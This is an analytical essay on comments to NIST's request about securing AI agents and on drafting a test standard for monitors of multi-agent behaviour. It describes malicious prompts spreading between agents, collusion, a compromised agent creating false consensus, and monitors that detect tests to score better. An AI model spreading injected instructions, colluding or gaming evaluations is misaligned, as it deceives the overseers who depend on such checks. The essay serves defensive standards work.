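In January 2026, CAISI asked for advice on making AI agents secure. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* names three sources of risk: hostile data that agents read, models that somebody has tampered with, and models that do harm without an attack, for instance by pursuing the wrong goal. One question in the request is about threats specific to multi-agent systems.

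*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, counted over 80 substantive comments. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations took this view, and agent-specific overlays or profiles were among the most frequent requests. Extensions would probably be quicker to adopt, because many organisations already use the frameworks. But NIST would have to add what the frameworks lack, including any account of failures that arise between agents.

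Trade associations generally wanted voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe designs. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, says the government should define the safety outcomes it requires and let companies decide how to achieve them. It also calls the lack of standardised testing a significant barrier to adoption, and warns that agents may misinterpret one another's outputs. Requiring an outcome is of little use unless somebody can measure it, and laboratories don't yet have a shared way to measure effects between agents.

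According to Wallsten and Lam, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the higher figure takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If the claim were about a group of systems, every run would have to include the whole group.

Voluntary guidance can also become hard to refuse. Wallsten and Lam expect that courts will treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers will include it in their requirements. They are particularly concerned about agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own designs. If NIST chose one of these designs, its owner would gain a lasting advantage.

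### Designs and measurements

Anthropic argues that it is too early to prescribe how agents should interact securely, because companies are still trying many arrangements and a rule written now might not suit the ones that work best. It also describes three specific dangers. An agent may trust another agent's summary of a web page more than the page itself, so malicious text becomes more trusted as agents pass it on. An agent that delegates a task may pass on permissions that the second agent shouldn't have. A compromised agent may persuade others and create a false consensus.

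The same letter points out that using several agents can improve security, because one agent can read untrusted material without access to anything important. A rule against certain connections could therefore remove a safeguard. Anthropic would prefer NIST to develop terminology, measurements and realistic test environments.

Anthropic develops agents, so it has an interest in avoiding rules on their design, but its distinction is still useful. A requirement that every message pass through a supervising agent would lock in one design, while a test that compares the whole system's failures with those predicted from its individual agents could apply to any.

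The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported non-profit, lists multi-agent interaction among five areas that need research and guidance. It also notes a lack of guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely. The Forum makes this request briefly and doesn't say what researchers should measure. It does ask for repeatable measurements, but of agents' reliability and their resistance to malicious instructions.

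In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, make much more specific requests. They ask CAISI to study interactions at realistic speed and scale, including collusion and the spread of malicious instructions. They also ask it to stress-test networks of agents under sudden changes and support open standards for verifying agents' identities.

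Hayum and colleagues cite experiments to show why this research matters. In one, only two of 15 language models managed shared resources sustainably. In another, a malicious prompt in one agent's memory spread through a simulated network of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one conversations. If the number of affected agents had doubled every round, the fastest rate possible, the spread would have taken 20 rounds. They acknowledge that real deployments are less uniform, which would probably slow the spread.

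Their proposal most relevant to detection is a shared taxonomy of anomalous agent behaviour. It would define which indicators to monitor, which thresholds should trigger an alert, and how organisations should coordinate their responses. Agreeing on common indicators, such as messages per hour, seems achievable, but common thresholds are harder because a group that normally sends 100 messages an hour needs a different limit from one that sends 10,000. It may be better to agree on how to calculate a threshold from each group's baseline.

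Hayum and colleagues also suggest keeping records of agents' behaviour, but not the content of their messages, for a minimum period such as 30 days. Thirty days would have covered the four-day search for the mailing list in the AI Village, but not a change that takes months to become visible.

### Why the largest research gap isn't first in line for a standard

*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) makes the strongest case for assessing groups of agents. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, Mallah argues that certifying individual agents while ignoring the whole system "produces a false sense of security". Mallah's main example is Moltbook, where people may have caused much of the apparent coordination. But the argument doesn't depend on that example, since certifying each bookseller's program separately would not have prevented the book's $23.7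 million price.

Mallah also says that no validated method exists for predicting emergent coordination or detecting it as it happens. The experiments with control charts and with Riedl's guessing game don't clearly provide one.

Even so, Mallah wants monitors for higher-risk deployments to be able to shut agents down without waiting for a person, because agents can act faster than people can respond. This could limit the damage from a real failure, but every false alarm would stop a healthy system. Similar monitors at many companies could also stop all their agents at once, much as trading firms withdrew together in the flash crash.

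Mallah ranks measuring emergent behaviour first among five research priorities, calling it the most critical gap between what security frameworks need and what research can deliver. For NIST's work on protocols and standards, however, Mallah recommends three other tasks, in this order: reliable shutdown and containment, ways to classify and undo agents' actions, and identity and authentication between agents.

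Mallah explains this order only by the roles of NIST and CAISI, but it also has a practical reason. A standard for detecting emergent coordination would need a method that different laboratories could repeat, and researchers have not yet produced one. Meanwhile, reliable shutdown could reduce harm, including harm from interactions that nobody yet understands.

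## How a detection method could become a standard

No method for detecting collective behaviour among AI agents is yet exact enough for two competent laboratories to be sure of getting the same result. But researchers have built some of the necessary parts, and several standards bodies are drafting documents on related subjects, so what is missing is fairly clear.

### What a test standard needs

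A test standard needs agreed terms, a defined quantity to measure, reference systems with known answers, a fixed procedure, a statement of uncertainty, trials in several laboratories and a common format for results. The order matters because laboratories can't, for example, agree on a procedure until they agree on what it should measure.

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, proposes definitions for the general terms. Evaluation means finding out how far something meets a documented set of criteria. Testing is a narrower term for determining a measurable characteristic by following a specified, repeatable procedure. By these definitions, an analyst who reads transcripts looking for collusion is evaluating the agents but not testing them. Terms for group behaviour are less settled. For example, Riedl and Rosas would call behaviour "emergent" only if it has a particular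 mathematical property, but many other researchers use the word more loosely.

The measurand is the exact quantity that a test should determine. "How well the monitor detects coordination" is too vague to be one. For example, the monitor might be a control chart with independent readings and limits three standard deviations from the mean. If an interaction shifts the group's behaviour by two standard deviations, the chart has a 97% chance of raising an alarm within 20 readings. If the shift is one standard deviation, the chance is 37%. A supplier could truthfully advertise either figure unless the measurand specifies the size of the shift.

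A usable measurand would specify the kind of interaction, its strength, the time allowed before an alarm and the permitted rate of false alarms. It should express strength in a unit that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the share of agents that end up repeating a false statement, because the same interaction can produce different-sized shifts on two monitors. Researchers haven't agreed on a measurand of this kind for groups of agents.

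A reference system here is a group of agents in which the testers plant an interaction and record when it starts. They need the starting time to calculate the delay before the alarm. Several research groups have built candidates. Helm and colleagues planted a phrase that spread from agent to agent, Zhou and colleagues injected faults at known steps, and Ma and colleagues used puzzles with known solutions. But each group built its system for its own purposes, and Helm and colleagues relied partly on a commercial model that its developer can withdraw. A laboratory that repeats a test in five years will need the same models, so in practice it will need stored copies of open models.

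The procedure has to settle details that look trivial. If an alarm stays on for five readings, one laboratory might count one false alarm and another five. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" even for the simpler task of scoring a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. The document invites comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which also covers agent systems.

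Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has almost the opposite aim. It introduces a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments of AI, including agentic systems. A customised assessment may suit an organisation better than a standard test would, but its results are hard to compare with those of other organisations.

Statistical methods for stating uncertainty exist, but nobody seems to have adapted them to monitors of this kind. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication AI 800-3, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The same confusion could arise with monitors, since planting one false statement 100 times shows little about how a monitor handles others. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST used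 statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A laboratory could apply the same methods to a monitor by treating each planted interaction as a question.

NIST lists how evaluators should identify and quantify sources of uncertainty among the questions it has yet to answer. In the pilot evaluation that included the travel planner and the meal planner, NIST had not finished working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final scores.

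Trials in several laboratories show whether the written procedure is complete. Suppose five laboratories each test the same monitor on 100 planted interactions and report 94, 91, 96, 78 and 93 detections. Counts would usually vary by about three by chance, so the fourth laboratory probably did something differently. Perhaps the procedure didn't specify how long the monitor could learn before the test began. The organisers would find the difference, rewrite the procedure and run the trial again. No trial of this kind seems to have been published for a monitor of groups of agents.

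Formats for records are more developed than formats for results. W3C's trace header is a finished standard, and OpenTelemetry's conventions cover much of what an agent does. Laboratories don't yet share a format for reporting a monitor's performance. Such a report would also have to include the version of the monitor and of every model, the thresholds, the number of runs planned and completed, and the time of each alarm.

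### A specimen test

The table shows an illustrative draft of one test for a monitor of collective behaviour. No standards body has adopted it, and a committee would have to debate every number.

| Part of the test | Specimen requirement |
|---|---|
| Reference system | Ten agents with memories, running on stored copies of two open models, that exchange messages and share files |
| Readings | 200 per run. The monitor learns its baseline from the first 100, and the laboratory scores the other 100 |
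| Quiet scenario | The agents do ordinary work and learn new facts. 100 runs |
| Sudden scenario | One agent begins spreading a false statement, which half the group repeats within 20 readings. At least 100 runs, each with a different statement |
| Gradual scenario | The same, but the spread takes 50 readings. At least 100 runs |
| Shared-news scenario | The agents have no links, and all of them read the same new document at once. 100 runs |
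| Start of each event | A random reading, which the laboratory hides from the monitor's operator |
| False alarms | No more than 5 per 1,000 readings in the quiet scenario, counting every reading that raises an alarm |
| Detection delay | An alarm within 20 readings of the start in the sudden scenario, or 50 in the gradual one |
| Detection rate | At least 90% in the sudden scenario. The laboratory reports the rate in the gradual scenario, with no minimum |

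The gradual scenario has no minimum because control charts have done badly on gradual change, and nobody knows what rate is achievable. The shared-news scenario has no minimum because the right result depends on the product. When every agent reads the same document, the group's behaviour changes, so a monitor of change may reasonably raise an alarm. A product sold as a detector of coordination should not raise one, because the agents cannot influence one another.

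The limits on delay and false alarms must be set together. A device that raised alarms at random, five times per 1,000 readings, would appear to detect 9.5% of the sudden cases within 20 readings and 63% within 200. The laboratory should therefore also report how often an alarm occurred in a window of the same length in the quiet runs.

Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 planted cases in the sudden scenario. That looks like a pass, but a monitor with a somewhat lower true rate could easily have had a lucky day. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

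(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, 0.90, *n* is the number of cases, 100, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or roughly 83% to 94%. A true rate of 85% would fit this result, so the monitor has not yet demonstrated "at least 90%".

For the bottom of the interval to reach 90%, the monitor would have to detect 96 of the 100 cases. Even a good monitor, with a true detection rate of 95%, would do this only about 44% of the time. With 400 cases, the same monitor would need 372 detections and would get them about 97% of the time. The laboratory has to fix the number of runs in advance, because a supplier that could keep adding runs until the figures looked good would have an unfair advantage.

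A committee could instead pass any monitor that detects 90 of 100. About one in ten monitors with a true detection rate of 85% would pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether approving a poor monitor is worse than rejecting a good one, which can't be determined statistically.

The false-alarm limit also needs a margin. The quiet scenario yields 10,000 scored readings, in which a monitor exactly at the limit would average 50 false alarms. A monitor may raise no more than 36 to show that its true rate is below the limit. This number assumes that false alarms are independent, but they tend to cluster, so the laboratory should calculate the margin from the variation between runs, which would probably lower the permitted number.

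### From a NIST draft to a consensus standard

NIST uses its Zero Drafts project, a pilot it announced in March 2025, to move its own drafts toward formal standards. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, writes a draft after public comment, revises it and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people had asked NIST for standards on some topics as soon as possible and also for advice from a much wider range of experts, which are hard to combine.

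The pilot covers two of the four topics NIST first offered: public documentation of models and datasets, and AI testing. The documentation draft came out for comment in July 2026. But testing was still at the outline stage on 30 July, according to NIST, more than ten months after its deadline for comments.

Even a finished testing draft would contain nothing like the specimen, because the outline proposes a general framework for choosing methods. It leaves the methods themselves to an appendix, since NIST considers the field too fast-moving to prescribe them. The outline does acknowledge the difficulty with groups, warning that evaluators can learn only a limited amount by testing components separately when those components influence one another in many directions. A later standard for monitors could use the framework's terms and add the measurand and the procedure.

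NIST plans to send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. This subcommittee writes AI standards for ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Other countries could decline to take up the draft. If SC 42 did take it up, NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor, and other countries could change the draft a great deal.

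*SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 participating national bodies, 26 observers, 40 published standards and 61 active projects. The committee's working groups mention agents mainly as a subject for possible future projects. The joint group on testing expects tests for systems that continue to learn to be at least five years away, and agents with lasting memories raise much the same problem.

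IEEE could also develop the standard. It already shares the software testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 with ISO and IEC, and NIST used that standard as one of the models for its outline. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names IEEE, OASIS, ITU-T and the Linux Foundation among the many organisations working on AI standards. Flanagan also finds less duplication than one might expect between W3C and the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's protocols. A proposer would first have to find out which of these organisations wanted the work.

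The most relevant testing proposal of 2026 is ISO/IEC 42119-8, proposed by Singapore, which would standardise benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard aims for results that other people can reproduce and compare. A test for monitors needs this too, but the announcement does not mention interactions between agents.

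Standards for logs are closer to completion. The scope of ISO/IEC 24970 includes common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that a European counterpart, EN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry. Both standards relate to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs automatically.

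According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. Another company's agent would presumably be part of the environment. If the final text made that explicit, logs under the Act would be much more useful for studying interactions. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025.

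China has gone furthest on standards written for agents. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that the country released seven national standards in June for how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call tools. According to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (Zhao, 2026), the standards are also meant to support common authentication and tracing of the whole process. These standards for connecting agents could make interactions easier to record, but people would still need a method for working out from the record what an interaction did.

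### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

Wallsten and Lam point out that buyers, insurers and courts can make NIST's guidance binding in practice. The same would be true of a consensus standard for monitors. If a company's agents caused a loss, for example, a customer suing for negligence could cite the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Even a company that had never agreed to follow the standard would have to explain why it hadn't followed it.

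EU law gives companies a reason to follow certain standards. If a standard becomes a harmonised standard under the AI Act and a provider follows it, the provider's system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but they then have to demonstrate it without that presumption. VDE says EN 18229-1 is intended to serve as a harmonised standard.

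Certification can add to the pressure, and buyers may misunderstand what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems. A company with good, certified procedures for managing AI can still run a monitor that misses half of all harmful interactions.

Courts have had little chance to confirm Wallsten and Lam's prediction for agents. If they are right, a committee should choose each number more carefully than the word "voluntary" suggests. The specimen's 90% is a round figure chosen for illustration, but a figure chosen the same way in a published standard could determine the outcome of lawsuits.

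### Objections to starting now

One scientific objection is that no monitor has reliably detected gradual harm in a group of agents, so a standard might endorse methods that don't work. But a test can compare monitors that work poorly, and a poor result on a common test is useful to a buyer. A more serious problem is that planted interactions cover only what the testers thought of, and suppliers would have a reason to concentrate on those and neglect the rest. A monitor that passed the specimen test would have shown that it can detect a spreading false statement, which is little evidence that it can detect tacit collusion. The standard's title and any certificate should therefore name the interaction tested.

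Standards also take a long time to develop. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says they usually take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, and concludes that such procedures can't keep pace with agents. ISO's list of new proposals for August (ISO, 2026) includes a governance framework for managing agents' trustworthiness, with a 36-month schedule. Members were still voting on whether to begin the project.

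Some parts of a detection standard would age faster than others. The definition of a false alarm and the method for calculating an interval should last for decades, but the reference agents may be out of date within a year. A committee could put the stable parts in the standard and let a laboratory maintain a dated list of reference agents. Whenever the list changed, the laboratory would test some monitors on both the old and new agents so that buyers could compare results from before and after the change.

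Suppliers may also tune their products to the test. If the same planted statements appear every time, a monitor could search for those statements and miss everything else. Publishing the procedure but keeping the test cases secret would partly solve this. NIST (2026) has started a programme on this principle called AI Technology Evaluation, which runs volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. According to NIST, every model gets the same data and metrics, and the first phase accepts only a very limited number of models. The programme doesn't test monitors, but the same arrangement would suit them.

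Even when the test cases are secret, a monitor could recognise the reference system and become more sensitive during the test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned up their emissions controls. A second check, with an interaction planted in a copy of the customer's own system, would make this much harder. Exact alarm limits should also stay secret, like a marketplace's triggers, so the specimen specifies how a monitor must perform and lets each operator set its own limits in private.

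Testing also costs money, and small firms can least afford it. Suppose a monitor puts 20 questions to each of the ten agents at every reading. One run takes 40,000 answers, and the specimen's 400 runs take 16 million. At a tenth of a cent per answer, that is $16,000, excluding the agents' ordinary work and the laboratory's staff. The cost would recur after every major change to the product. Wallsten and Lam found that among those who commented to NIST on agent security, only ACT, a trade association for app developers, directly raised the effect on competition. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

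The burden of testing depends on who has to do it. If each supplier tests its monitor once and publishes the result, a small firm that buys the monitor pays only a share of the testing cost, through the purchase price. If every firm that runs agents has to repeat the full test, many will give up either the monitor or the agents. A public testing service would help small suppliers. Users would still need to run a short local check, because a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on the agents it watches.

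The last objection, already raised about agent identity, is that a standard can lock in one supplier's design. Wallsten and Lam think it unlikely at present that one firm could capture the process, because the companies commenting to NIST sell many different parts of the technology and no single part is concentrated enough. But lock-in can happen without capture, because any choice of design favours its owner.

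Specifying results instead of designs removes much of that risk. The specimen records only when an alarm occurred, so the same test works for a control chart, a language model acting as judge or a simple count of messages. The details of a test can still favor some monitors. If all the reference agents ran on one company's model, monitors developed for that model would probably score better. This is one reason the specimen uses two models, though two may not be enough.

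### Records and reporting before pass marks

A committee could begin with formats for logs and results, or with minimum scores. A buyer with no statistician can understand a pass mark, and a regulator can enforce one. Without a minimum, a supplier with a poor monitor may publish its results in full and rely on customers not to read them. A company can also meet a standard for log formats without ever reading its logs.

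The argument for starting with formats is that nobody has the data needed to set a sensible pass mark. Until several laboratories have tested several monitors in the same way, a committee can't tell whether a pass mark of 90% is demanding or one that every product meets. Common records would also make it easier to build realistic reference systems, since testers could base planted interactions on real incidents.

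Some of the fields are uncontroversial. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* suggests an inventory that lists each agent's identifier, creator, owner, triggers, connectors and links to data sources. These fields are enough to start an interaction graph, and recording them doesn't require agreement about what emergence is.

Mistakes in a format are also easier to correct than a mistaken pass mark, which is hard to undo once contracts, insurance policies and court decisions refer to it. When OpenTelemetry renamed the field for a model's provider, people could find older records by searching for both names. Formats can still favour whoever already uses them, and large suppliers are moving ahead without formal standards bodies. iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports that those companies have formed a consortium. An open standards process would at least give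 smaller firms a chance to object.

It would be reasonable to standardise records and agent identifiers first, then a common test whose results suppliers must publish in full, with no minimum score. Pass marks could follow once trials in several laboratories had shown how much results vary, and they should probably differ by use. An operator of payment agents might accept a false alarm every day to catch fraud early, while a hospital could do harm by stopping its supply-ordering agents that often. Buyers who know how missed detections and false alarms would affect them needn't wait for pass marks. They could use the published results to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate in their contracts.
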